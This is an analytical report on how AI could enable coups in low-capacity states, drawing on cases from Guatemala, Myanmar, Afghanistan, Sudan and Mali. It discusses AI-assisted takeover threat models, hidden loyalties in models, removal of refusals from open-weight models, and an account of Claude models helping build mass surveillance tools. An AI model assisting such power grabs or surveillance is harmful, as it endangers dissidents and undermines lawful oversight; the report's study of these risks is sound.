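A more specific argument from 2026 is that AI-enabled coups will happen first in countries that use frontier AI but don't produce it. Their economies and armed forces would depend on American or Chinese models, and these countries couldn't switch models or correct what the models did. A foreign company or government might then help a local faction take power in return for minerals, market access or political support. Once the methods had worked in countries with few safeguards, others would copy them, eventually in the developers' home countries.

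Who can use AI to stage a coup depends largely on whose rights the developer protects. In a dispute with the US Department of War, the American developer Anthropic objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans but did not seek the same protection for people elsewhere. Those who think low-capacity states are most exposed conclude from this that a model that refused to help with a coup in Washington might still help with one abroad. That could happen, but a refusal learned in training isn't automatically limited to one country. The developer would have to make an exception, or the model would have to misjudge a request because it handled the country's language and politics poorly.

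The historical analogy is United Fruit, an American company that was Guatemala's largest landowner and controlled its main railway and Atlantic port. In 1952 the government of Jacobo Árbenz began redistributing large areas of unused farmland. It took much of United Fruit's land and offered compensation at the low value the company had declared for tax. United Fruit lobbied Washington against Árbenz. In June 1954 Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled officer whom the CIA had armed, invaded with a few hundred men while a CIA radio station broadcast exaggerated accounts of their progress. The invaders made little headway, but Guatemala's commanders refused to fight them because they feared that American troops would follow if the invasion failed. Árbenz resigned on 27 June.

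Guatemala does show that a foreign power can bring down a weak government with a tiny force if it can change what the army expects. It is less good evidence about companies. United Fruit had no army, and historians still disagree about how much its lobbying mattered compared with Washington's fear of communism. The argument also describes the company's conduct as perfectly legal in the United States, yet the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against it five days after Árbenz resigned. (The phrase "banana republic" doesn't come from this episode either. The writer O. Henry coined it half a century earlier, with Honduras in mind.)

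An AI supplier would also have different interests from a plantation owner. Árbenz could seize United Fruit's land because it was in Guatemala, and losing it gave the company a reason to want him gone. An AI company that serves a country from data centres abroad has few assets in that country for the government to seize. The company therefore has less reason to overthrow the government, but the government also has less leverage over the company.

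The other analogy is more recent. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that technicians from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had personally helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on their opponents (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Wall Street Journal claims Huawei Technologies staff helped Zambia & Uganda*). According to Ugandan security officials, intelligence officers spent days in 2018 trying to get into the WhatsApp and Skype messages of Bobi Wine, a singer turned opposition politician. When their spyware failed, they asked Huawei staff who worked in the same offices for help. In Zambia, Huawei technicians reportedly got into the communications of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site, and the police tracked and arrested the bloggers (Woodhams 2019, *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech*).

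Huawei entirely rejected a newspaper report that it had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. It said that an internal investigation had cleared its employees and that it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" for such work. Klein's *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents* reports that both governments also denied the story and that a lawyer for Huawei wrote to the newspaper to complain of false statements.

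The evidence is stronger for Zambia than for Uganda. The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) notes that Zambia's ruling party had already announced on Facebook that police and Huawei experts had tracked down four bloggers. A party might exaggerate its reach to scare critics, but the post is hard to reconcile with the government's denial. The Ugandan account rests on what security officials told the newspaper, whose investigation found no evidence that Huawei had spied in Africa for Beijing.

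If the accounts are accurate, a foreign supplier's employees gave two incumbents skills that their own security services lacked. An AI model might one day provide the same skills without a technician on site. But nobody staged a coup in either country. Zambia's president, Edgar Lungu, lost the 2021 election and left office, while Uganda's Yoweri Museveni won another term that year. Woodhams also describes British and Israeli companies selling spyware in Africa, so Chinese companies are not the only ones willing to supply such tools.

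The frequency of ordinary coups suggests that developing countries will be affected first, though none of these cases can show it. Coups already happen mostly in poorer countries, so the first one in which plotters use AI to forge a general's voice or help plan the takeover will probably happen in a poor country too, even if AI raises the risk by the same proportion everywhere. A coup by robot soldiers, however, would need a heavily automated army, and rich countries and China are much closer to having one.

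### Mythos and smaller plots

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some writers on AI governance concluded that certain coups had become more plausible, because a few people with such a model could disable an important system at a critical moment, which would previously have taken a team of skilled hackers. They also expected similar capabilities to reach other developers and, eventually, open-weight models.

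Disabling a system is only part of a coup, however. In Niger, state television went off the air for about an hour and the mutiny still failed. Hackers could perhaps have kept it off for longer, or cut the palace's telephone lines. But losing the broadcast doesn't necessarily persuade an officer who is waiting to see who wins to change sides, and if the mobile network goes down as well, the plotters can't tell him that they are winning. They need to take over the government's channels to make their announcement, and then put enough troops on the streets to make it believable. Mythos-class AI could help them take over the channels, but they would still need the troops.

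The same writers had doubts about the restriction. Anthropic gave early access to selected organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their own systems. This sensibly gave defenders a head start, but it also let one company decide whose infrastructure mattered most, with no agreed rules for doing so. A government that Anthropic left out could not use the model to look for flaws in its own networks. Anthropic still set the terms when it widened access in June by releasing a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that diverted some requests to a weaker one.

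Restricting access to an advanced AI model should reduce coup attempts against a weak government, because fewer potential plotters can get the model. But it also gives those who do have access, including the developer and possibly its home government, a larger advantage over everyone else.

### Detecting plots and strengthening incumbents

A smaller plot is also easier to keep secret. If each member independently has a chance *q* of exposing it, by carelessness or betrayal, the chance that a plot with *n* members stays secret is

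$$(1-q)^n$$

AI could reduce *n* by doing some of the plotters' work. It could also raise *q*, since the government can use it to search phone records, messages and camera footage for signs of a conspiracy. With invented numbers, the two effects look like this:

| Members of the plot | Stays secret if *q* = 3% | Stays secret if *q* = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30% | 8% |
| 10 | 74% | 54% |

If AI cuts the plot from forty people to ten and also doubles *q*, the risk of exposure from each member, the plot's chance of staying secret still rises from 30% to 54%. The government would have to raise *q* to about 11.5%, nearly four times its original level, to cancel the plotters' gain. But a low-capacity state may well acquire AI surveillance long before it has automated soldiers. The plot would then still need forty members, and its chance of staying secret would fall from 30% to 8%, so on these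 numbers early adoption of AI protects the incumbent.

There is reason to expect surveillance to arrive first. East Germany's secret police had about one spy for every 66 citizens, more than most dictatorships could recruit and train. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright point out in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020) that a government can now buy surveillance technology abroad and train a small group to use it, sometimes with foreign help. It can use the same tools to watch its own officials. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026), Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues think such imports matter most in countries that never built a mass surveillance system.

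Carrozza and colleagues also describe the limits of surveillance technology. China combines its cameras and filters with neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, yet protests there have continued to rise. Buying the cameras doesn't give a low-capacity state these local organisations. Software may identify a disloyal colonel, but the president still needs a loyal unit to arrest him, and the colonel's friends may command the nearest unit.

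The statistical evidence mostly favours incumbents, but only slightly. Frantz and colleagues found that digital repression was associated with a lower risk of protest and with more torture and imprisonment, so rulers seem to add it to older methods of repression. Its association with longer-lasting regimes was small and not statistically significant. In *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, Yoo and Moon (2025) studied 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014 and found that leaders who used more online disinformation were more likely to survive in office. They think disinformation helps leaders justify purges and deter rivals within the elite. Their data predate generative AI, so they can't show what AI-written propaganda adds.

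*When Algorithms Replace Parties* (Martínez Pérez, 2026) examines AI surveillance in 65 authoritarian regimes between 2000 and 2023. Adoption was associated with smaller ruling coalitions, more cohesive elites and more personal rule. One explanation is that insiders who know they are being watched become wary of talking to each other, so the ruler needs to share power with fewer of them. The comparison accounts for fixed differences between countries, but rulers who were already concentrating power may have been keener to buy surveillance. Elites may also appear cohesive only because their members are afraid.

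A ruler who can govern with a smaller coalition is also better placed for a self-coup. Forethought describes a president using AI to enforce neglected laws against opponents and replacing independent officials, even at the electoral commission, with obedient AI systems. Davidson told AXRP that AI makes takeovers by sitting leaders considerably more plausible. He added that established democracies already resist military coups better than they resist the gradual removal of checks on a leader. These takeovers can be hard to date because a president may spend years filling the courts and legislature with supporters.

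The exposure formula does not count a successful self-coup as destabilization, because the government keeps its authority and may increase it. AI surveillance could therefore reduce a country's measured exposure while making its government much worse. Surveillance may also protect the president only temporarily, because whoever runs the system can see what the president sees. That may make the head of intelligence the most dangerous potential plotter.

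### Which safeguards a weak state could enforce

Forethought recommends safeguards for AI companies and governments, but says this part of its analysis is specific to democracies. Low-capacity states would struggle to implement most of these safeguards, for different reasons.

Audits for secret loyalties are the least likely to work. Auditors should ideally see a model's internals, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code. The United States could make this access a condition of a large military contract. A small importing country would have to trust an audit by the developer or a foreign government, and a foreign auditor might have little interest in finding a loyalty that served its own country.

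Buying from several suppliers is more practical. Forethought recommends that militaries get their systems from multiple providers so that no single one can subvert enough of them for a coup. A poor country could at least avoid using the same AI for the army, the presidential guard and the police. Using different systems costs more and takes more skilled staff. Lenders may influence the choice of supplier, since Chinese loans often pay for the telecoms networks that Huawei builds in Africa, according to Woodhams. The suppliers also have to be independent, because three local contractors reselling the same developer's model would deliver systems with the same hidden loyalties and flaws.

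The person most likely to break rules on government use of AI may also control their enforcement. Forethought proposes that government AI should follow the law and serve no party's interests, and that no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. But a president who controls the courts can have them declare almost anything legal, and an AI system that follows the law would then have to obey. Leaders who fear their armies also have strong reasons to keep new weapons under their own command.

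A developer can enforce some rules from abroad, through its contract and by training its models to refuse certain requests. This is one of the few checks that a president can't abolish by decree. But it also gives a foreign company a say in who governs the country, and the company may be slow to notice a power grab in a small market. The check also doesn't apply to open-weight models, which users can retrain to remove the refusals.

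Simpler precautions depend less on the courts or the supplier. Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, and fitting the weapons with a remote off-switch that works even if the AI misbehaves. A government can also delay buying the weapons and keep using soldiers, who can refuse an illegal order. But soldiers can also stage a coup, so a president who fears one might prefer autonomous weapons.

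## Seizing telecoms, identity records and payment systems from inside the country

Most low-capacity states have mobile networks, identity databases and payment apps that plotters could take over, though they have no automated army. A group can control these systems across the whole country if it has soldiers in a few buildings or legal power over the people who manage the systems. Foreign suppliers can hold similar power from abroad, but that is a separate problem. The best-documented cases are from Myanmar, Afghanistan and Sudan between 2021 and 2024, and AI played no known part in them. The evidence about AI comes from 2026 and concerns surveillance.

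### How a few buildings can reach everyone

A mobile operator records who called whom, when, for how long and through which tower, to bill customers and run the network. The tower shows roughly where the caller was. If customers must show an identity card to buy a SIM, the operator can also link the records to a name. If people keep their money in an app on the same phone, cutting off their service also cuts off their access to that money. Whoever controls the operator can therefore watch people, silence them, or demand something in return for restoring service.

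States used to need decades to build what Mann called infrastructural power, through tax offices, censuses and police posts in every district. A mobile network gives even a weak state some of that power within a few years, but whoever seizes the equipment takes it over.

States that built these systems quickly often put them in very few places. According to *Internet Lifeline Sudan* (Lanfranchi, Yassien and Elmurtada, 2024), Sudan had four telecoms companies, but most of the infrastructure belonged to the partly state-owned Sudatel and, to a lesser extent, Canar, and a single large data centre in Khartoum carried much of the load. American sanctions had made imported equipment scarce and expensive, which probably discouraged companies from building a second large data centre. In Afghanistan, foreign donors paid for many of the identity and payroll systems, and former staff believed that the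 main servers were in ministries and the Supreme Court in Kabul. A new system is cheapest to run where there are already engineers, guards and reliable electricity, and in a weak state that may mean only the capital.

A country with few digital systems can still be vulnerable to losing one. Only 31% of Sudanese used the internet in 2019. Yet Reuters' *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (2024) reports that by early 2024, after ten months of civil war, commerce depended largely on e-wallets because incomes had dried up, thieves had taken people's belongings and the banks were struggling. The payment apps had become a chokepoint, a system whose loss stops many services and has no quick substitute.

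### Myanmar: orders to the operators

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021. In the months before, telecoms companies had received secret orders to install equipment that would let the army listen to calls freely, according to Reuters' *Telenor sale of Myanmar unit stalls as junta seeks local buyer participation*. The state owned one of the country's four mobile operators, a military-linked company part-owned another, and Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar owned the other two. The army could threaten the foreign companies' staff, so it didn't need to own the companies.

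Telenor published a log of the orders it received. The first, on the day of the coup, was for a nationwide shutdown, which was lifted within hours. Orders followed to block Facebook on 4 February and Twitter and Instagram on 5 February. The data network went down again for a day on 6 February. After a week of further orders to block particular addresses, Telenor stopped publishing the log, later citing the safety of its employees. On 15 March the junta cut mobile data across the country, which made it harder for activists to organise protests, as NDTV reported. The junta also barred senior foreign telecoms executives from leaving without permission.

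Telenor refused to switch on the interception equipment, which Norwegian and EU sanctions covered, and decided to leave Myanmar. It sold its business there, which had 18 million subscribers, to the Lebanese company M1 Group for $105 million, completing the sale in March 2022. The call records stayed with the business. Myanmar Now's *Myanmar clients sue Norway's Telenor for giving data to junta* reports that, according to the plaintiffs in a later lawsuit, the sale gave a military-linked company customers' data and the surveillance equipment.

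The junta was already getting records before the sale. In September 2026 Norwegian police charged Telenor with suspected complicity in crimes against humanity because its subsidiary had repeatedly given the junta customers' past traffic data, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Myanmar-saken*. Under Norwegian law, this kind of charge makes the company a formal suspect, and prosecutors decide later whether to indict. A Norwegian court has also allowed a class action over at least 1,253 phone numbers. The claimants link the data to the execution of one prominent dissident and the imprisonment of another, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. Telenor does not deny handing over data, but argues in *Investigation and charges in the Myanmar case* that employees who disobeyed risked prison, torture or death.

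It is harder to show what the junta did with a particular record. The authorities re-arrested one claimant, Aung Thu, at the prison gate as he was about to leave in October 2021. He was then sentenced to five years under terrorism laws. SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military* says phone data likely helped convict him, but he never saw the evidence at his trial.

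Myanmar's army issued most of these orders after it had taken power, so the networks helped it fight resistance more than they helped it overthrow the government. They also didn't give the army control of the country. In February 2022, Telenor said Myanmar was in a conflict resembling a civil war.

### Afghanistan: records left for the Taliban

The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 after winning a war, and acquired the old government's records along with its buildings. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, from March 2022, examined six systems. The evidence that the Taliban could use them varied a great deal:

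| System | Whose records | Evidence of Taliban access by March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| National identity card | Everyone who enrolled | A Taliban commander said his unit was searching national biometric systems |
| US military biometric system | At least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, including some who worked for Americans | The Taliban reportedly captured handheld scanners that could store several thousand profiles each |
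| Afghan police biometric system | Criminal suspects, soldiers and police | Unknown |
| Army and police payroll | Soldiers, police, their relatives and character witnesses | Accounts conflict |
| Intelligence service payroll | Intelligence staff | One former official said the Taliban had everything, which Human Rights Watch could not verify |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges and their families | Judges believed so, on circumstantial evidence |

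The clearest account of actual use comes from a former military commander whom the Taliban held for twelve days in November 2021. They took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with an American handheld device, and told him they would kill him if it confirmed he had been in the military. It found no match, and they eventually let him go. A judge known for work against domestic violence said that Taliban members had looked for her at her mother's house. She believed that only the Supreme Court's system contained that address. Other judges had heard that a colleague had been identified by his fingerprints when he tried to renew his passport.

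Human Rights Watch also documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first eleven weeks after the takeover, but did not show that databases led the Taliban to them. Neighbours, informers or captured paper lists could also have identified them. The organisation's researcher, quoted in Coda Story, said that the Taliban had other ways to find people, but that the databases gave them more information on more people and made hiding harder. Before the takeover, in 2016 and 2017, journalists reported that Taliban fighters had stopped buses, scanned the passengers and executed those they identified as members of the security forces. According to Privacy International's *Afghanistan*, nobody established where the data for those scans came from.

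The army and police payroll database was potentially the most dangerous. It held about half a million records with at least 40 fields each, according to Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases*. One former official told a journalist that the Taliban could use it. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell and believed the Americans had taken the servers out of the country.

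Such records might also matter before a government falls. In the earlier coup example, an officer who stayed loyal got −10 if the coup succeeded, because the new rulers dismissed him, and he joined only if he put its chances above 60%. Suppose that the new rulers can instead use the payroll to find him and his family, so that his payoff is −30. Joining is then better whenever

$$40p - 30 > -30p$$

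that is, when *p* is above about 43%. A weaker plot could win him over. Nobody has shown that Afghan soldiers thought this way in 2021, but one former deputy commander had registered for his identity card as a farmer because he had expected for years that the Taliban would get the records.

### Sudan: two shutdowns

Sudan's army seized power on 25 October 2021 and cut the internet the same day. Operators first disabled all mobile data. After service briefly returned, they blocked traffic from outside Sudan but still carried services hosted inside it, such as banking and taxi apps, according to Global Voices' *In Sudan the court stands on the side of unrestricted access* (2021). The new rulers could therefore disrupt their opponents without stopping every payment. Euronews (2021) reported that the shutdown hampered groups trying to organise strikes and civil disobedience.

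A consumer group sued the telecoms companies for breaking their contracts with subscribers. The court ordered them to restore service, first to the people who had sued and then to everyone. The regulator told the companies to keep service off, claiming that the state of emergency overrode any other institution's decision. The court then issued arrest warrants for the companies' chief executives, and service began to return on 18 November, after 25 days. The warrants may not be the only reason, since three days later the generals reinstated the prime minister they had deposed. But the court and the regulator had given the companies conflicting orders, and control of the network depended on which of the two the managers feared more.

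The second shutdown came during the war between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that held most of Khartoum, including the telecoms companies' headquarters. Four industry sources told Reuters that the RSF began shutting down the networks on 5 February 2024 and finished two days later. Its soldiers had threatened to shut them down unless engineers restored service in Darfur, a western region that the RSF largely controlled and that had been offline for months. An RSF source denied any involvement. The head of Zain, a Kuwaiti-owned operator, blamed the Darfur outage on a lack of fuel and safe access for engineers, while some civil society groups blamed the army.

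Almost 30 million people lost internet and telephone service, in many places for weeks. They couldn't use e-wallets, and relatives abroad couldn't send them money. Volunteer groups that fed people in Khartoum had used the same apps to buy food and the same networks to coordinate deliveries. Amnesty International's *Sudan* (2024) quotes one organiser who said most of the group's soup kitchens in greater Khartoum had stopped working. In Khartoum Bahri, across the river from the capital, volunteers linked civilian deaths to the kitchens closing, according to Sudan Tribune's *Internet outage halts food aid, leading to deaths in Khartoum* (2024). The army-run authorities, who had moved their offices and servers to Port Sudan on the coast, couldn't issue passports until the connection there returned.

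Of these cases, the 2024 blackout comes closest to destabilization through infrastructure capture alone, since it paralysed services that the government and population relied on. But the government had already lost its capital, and it is doubtful that the blackout weakened its authority much further.

### What AI adds for whoever holds the records

Records on millions of people are of limited use if officials have to read them one by one. If a security service has 100 analysts who each work 2,000 hours a year, and it takes an hour to go through one person's calls, contacts and movements, they can examine 200,000 people a year. In a country with 25 million SIM cards, examining each one once would take 125 years. The service therefore has to decide in advance whom to suspect, unless AI can do the reading.

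Mali's state intelligence service now has a system of about this size. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single subscriber, probably a consultant in the capital, Bamako, who did most of the engineering for a platform called Lakana 360 with Claude models. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards, flag those who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric registry. An AI model writes a dossier on any phone number an official enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the subscriber had the check for one removed from the dossier tool, and the platform can keep the data indefinitely.

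Lakana 360 runs on local machines with local AI models. Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account interrupted the software work but didn't stop the platform. The consultant also didn't need the most capable AI, since all the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report involved models below its Fable and Mythos classes.

The same report describes a Chinese intelligence unit concerned with religious affairs. The unit once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. One operator ran four workstreams at once, on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong. Claude read material in several languages and filled in templates covering each target's scandals and possible points of leverage. In Iran, a unit used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts.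 The Iranian unit also built a new interface for a national case system in which each person's file lists their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab headed "action".

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper rather than changing whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). That describes China well, since the office there was already doing this work with more people. The change is probably larger for Mali, which could never have hired the engineers and analysts but now has a system that covers nearly everyone with a phone. Anthropic doesn't name any arrest that resulted from the system, so there is evidence of what it can do, but not yet of what it has done to the opposition.

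People still have to investigate and arrest the suspects that software identifies. Suppose plotters hold 1,000 of the 25 million SIM cards, and the software flags 80% of those cards and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 800 cards correctly and about 25,000 wrongly. A capable police force could investigate many of these leads, but a weak one might arrest people at random or choose those it already disliked. Such arrests are a poor way to find plotters, though they can still frighten people into silence.

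Lakana 360 should protect Mali's junta by making it riskier for disloyal officers to meet. But if the rebels or another group of officers take Bamako, they may inherit a working platform with years of stored calls, whereas the Taliban had only scattered databases and captured scanners.

### Where capture fails

During the 2021 shutdown in Sudan, people got online with foreign SIM cards that relatives sent from abroad, according to Internet Society's *National shutdown*. A phone with a foreign SIM connects to local towers as a visitor and its data goes through the foreign operator, so this works as long as the towers are on. Where they are off, as in much of Sudan in 2024, the phone has to reach a tower across the border, which Lanfranchi and colleagues say is possible from up to about 40 to 50 kilometres away.

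Satellite internet doesn't need local towers. People smuggled Starlink terminals into Sudan after activating them in neighbouring countries, and for many they became the only connection. But access still depends on whoever owns the terminal. RSF soldiers sold access to civilians, often at high prices, and the army banned the devices in its own territory because the RSF was using them. Cash was a poor fallback too, because the blackout was causing a severe cash shortage, according to Radio Dabanga's *Emergency room*.

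Staff can also refuse to cooperate. The Taliban detained two senior employees of a company that maintained one of the Afghan systems to force it to keep the system running, but the company still refused. Telenor refused to activate interception but handed over call records, so a refusal may cover only part of what the new rulers want. Refusals may also matter less as AI improves. The Iranian unit gave Claude the case system's source code and got a working interface, the kind of job a new regime would once have needed the old engineers to do. New rulers who could do this with open-weight models wouldn't need a foreign developer's permission either.

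Shutting down a network also hurts the rulers who order it. Sudan's telecoms companies reportedly lost $6 million a day in 2021, or about $150 million over the 25 days if the losses were steady. In Myanmar the junta later drew up a list of permitted services, including more than 300 business applications and over 50 banking and payment firms. CSIS's *Months After Coup, Myanmar Accelerates Toward Surveillance State* describes this as a failed attempt to make the country attractive to business again. But the list let the junta restore banking while still blocking other sites, much as Sudan's generals had kept local apps running. Rulers lose less by keeping a network closed when they can exempt selected services.

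The 2024 blackout turned out badly for the RSF too. Its threat to cut service had worked only while the companies had nowhere else to put their equipment. Khartoum's main data centre had survived months of fighting around it, possibly because both sides needed it. After the RSF closed it, Sudatel's engineers quickly opened another in Port Sudan, in army territory. Access Now's *The Sudan conflict* (2024) records that Zain did the same and restored its services on 3 March. Service came back mostly in the east at first, while Khartoum, much of which the RSF held, stayed largely offline.

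### Keeping records from the next rulers

Governments and telecom operators can limit what can be seized by collecting less data and deleting it sooner. Afghanistan's identity card system recorded religion, ethnicity, tribal links and profession, none of which officials need to verify someone's identity. Five of the six judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed had hidden their occupation when they registered. This protected them but made the government's records less accurate, whereas leaving profession off the form would have protected everyone. Operators could likewise delete call records as soon as they finish billing. In Myanmar, the operators' licences required them to store the data, so the rules would have had to change before the coup.

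Splitting databases limits how much data someone can get by seizing one building. Offices in Afghanistan's seven main regions could see identity records only for their own region, although staff in Kabul with the right permissions could see everything. Bad administration had also left many of the country's biometric systems unfinished and poorly connected to each other, which FindBiometrics thought could slow the Taliban down. A government that deliberately keeps police, health and identity records apart gives up some convenience and some protection against fraud, and AI can make the separation less useful by matching names and faces across databases not designed to work together. Separate encryption keys, held by different institutions, would be harder to get around.

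Networks and payment systems need duplication instead, because the danger is that they will stop working. Lanfranchi and colleagues recommend several smaller data centres around Sudan, a larger role for small telecoms companies and support for several ways of getting online. More sites cost more to guard, and copying an identity database to all of them would give a militia more places to steal it from. Payment systems can be spread out more safely if each site holds only the data it needs to process transactions.

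The hardest safeguard to arrange is a plan to destroy or move records in an emergency. If the account of the Afghan payroll servers is right, somebody removed them a week before Kabul fell. Access Now's *Civil society calls on international actors in Afghanistan to secure digital identity* (2021), a public appeal to secure the remaining databases, came ten days after the city fell. In Myanmar, Telenor argued that it couldn't ask local employees to delete data illegally while the junta was in charge. Officials therefore have to decide beforehand what would trigger the order and who may give it, and that person should probably be out of the new rulers' reach. They also need a backup, because a false alarm could otherwise leave soldiers unpaid and citizens unable to prove who they are. Keeping the backup abroad protects it from a local coup but gives a foreign company or government a copy of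 the country's records.

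## Dependence on foreign cloud services, cables and AI suppliers

A government that keeps its records and software abroad depends on foreign companies and the states that regulate them. Either might cut off a service or copy the data passing through it, and services can also fail by accident. AI played no known part in most of the cases in this section. The main exception is a US order in June 2026 that took two of the most capable AI models offline worldwide.

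### What a government service runs on

Suppose a ministry in a small West African country rents an AI model to check pension claims. A clerk's request travels through an undersea cable to a data centre in Europe, where an American developer's model processes the claim on machines rented out by a cloud company. The chips in those machines probably came from a factory in Taiwan. The answer returns by cable. If any of these stops working, the pension check stops too, however competent the ministry is.

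| Layer | Who controls it | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly American designers and Taiwanese factories, under US export controls | Existing machines keep running, but the country can't add to them or replace them |
| Data centres | Their owners and the government of the territory they stand on | Services stop at once unless a copy runs elsewhere |
| Cloud services | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with Chinese rivals such as Alibaba and Huawei | Users lose email, files and applications the same day |
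| Undersea cables | Groups of telecoms companies and, increasingly, Google and Meta | Foreign services become slow or unreachable, while local ones may survive |
| AI models | The developer, if the model is rented; the user, if it is an open-weight model on the user's own machines | A rented model stops the same day, but a downloaded one keeps running |

A cloud provider could stop a ministry's work in a morning by closing its account. This is a more plausible route to destabilization than a chip embargo, which would take years to weaken a government.

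Most low-capacity states have very little AI computing equipment at home. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, maps where the largest cloud companies offer chips suited to AI. It calls countries with chips good enough to develop models the Compute North, countries with chips better suited to running finished models the Compute South, and countries with neither Compute Deserts. Oxford figures in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* show 132 computing hubs in only 33 countries, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. South Africa was the only host in Africa, and Brazil the only one in South America. The count covers public clouds, not machines that governments and companies keep for themselves.

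A country may not control the data centres on its territory. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu) therefore also examines which countries' companies own the data centres and make the chips. American companies operate roughly half of data-centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment. Other countries are unlikely to catch up soon, since the United States and China attract about 65% of global investment in AI, according to figures in *Computer Weekly*.

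### How control of a hub becomes power

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why a few countries control the hubs of global networks. New banks join the payment network that other banks already use, and new customers tend to choose the cloud company with the lowest costs and the most services. Each choice makes the hub more attractive to the next customer. Businesses build these hubs to save money, but a state with legal authority over one can use it against other countries.

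Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit a network hub. In the panopticon effect, the state reads information that passes through the hub. They take the name from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. In the chokepoint effect, the state limits or denies other countries' use of the hub. Britain had both options before the First World War, when it dominated the communications and insurance that world trade relied on.

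A state also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner cooperate. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could both monitor international bank messages and cut banks off from them. They judged that the United States could also monitor internet traffic, but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that another country be cut off from the internet. The June 2026 order showed that the United States does have the legal means to demand such a cutoff for AI models, because export controls bind the developer directly.

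The main counter-argument, which Farrell and Newman associate with the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, is that dependence is mutual. There are several hubs, and more appear over time, so coercing customers eventually drives them to other hubs. This argument applies better to large economies than to weak states, since Microsoft would lose a great deal of business if India turned against it but very little if Chad did.

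### Denial

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended its services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy because of EU sanctions, although neither company is European. The EU had sanctioned Nayara, whose refinery can process 400,000 barrels a day, on 18 July, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. Employees lost Outlook and Teams, and Nayara turned to the Indian provider Rediff for email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. In PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that it couldn't reach its own data despite having paid for its licences in full.

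WorldECR (2025) reported that the Delhi High Court issued notice of Nayara's lawsuit on 28 July and that Microsoft restored service two days later, before the hearing. The suspension lasted between two and eight days, depending on which reported start date is correct. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates the start to the Monday, apparently 28 July, while other Indian reports date it to 22 July.

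Nayara cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, both of which followed from the sanctions themselves. After its email was restored, Nayara said that business continuity had not suffered, a much calmer account than the one it gave when it sued.

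Accounts differ on what happened to the email of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), after President Trump imposed sanctions on him on 6 February 2025. In May, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) quoted court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company's actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to ...", according to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*.

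Both statements can be true. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and that it had never suspended services to the court as a whole. Who disconnected him is still unclear. Hugh Milward, a senior Microsoft executive, told British MPs on the Business and Trade Committee that the court had made the decision, "not Microsoft" (*UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). Microsoft later asked the MPs to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, so it is hard to rely on the claim that the court decided alone. The court has since chosen to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

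Suppliers sometimes withdraw services on their own judgment. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September, Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Many people will approve of that decision, but a company still judged how a foreign military was using its products and withdrew some of them.

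The closest that governments have come so far to being denied an AI model was on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company that day to bar all foreign nationals from its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign nationals from other users, so it switched both models off for all customers. It understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and it complied while arguing that the flaw was minor.

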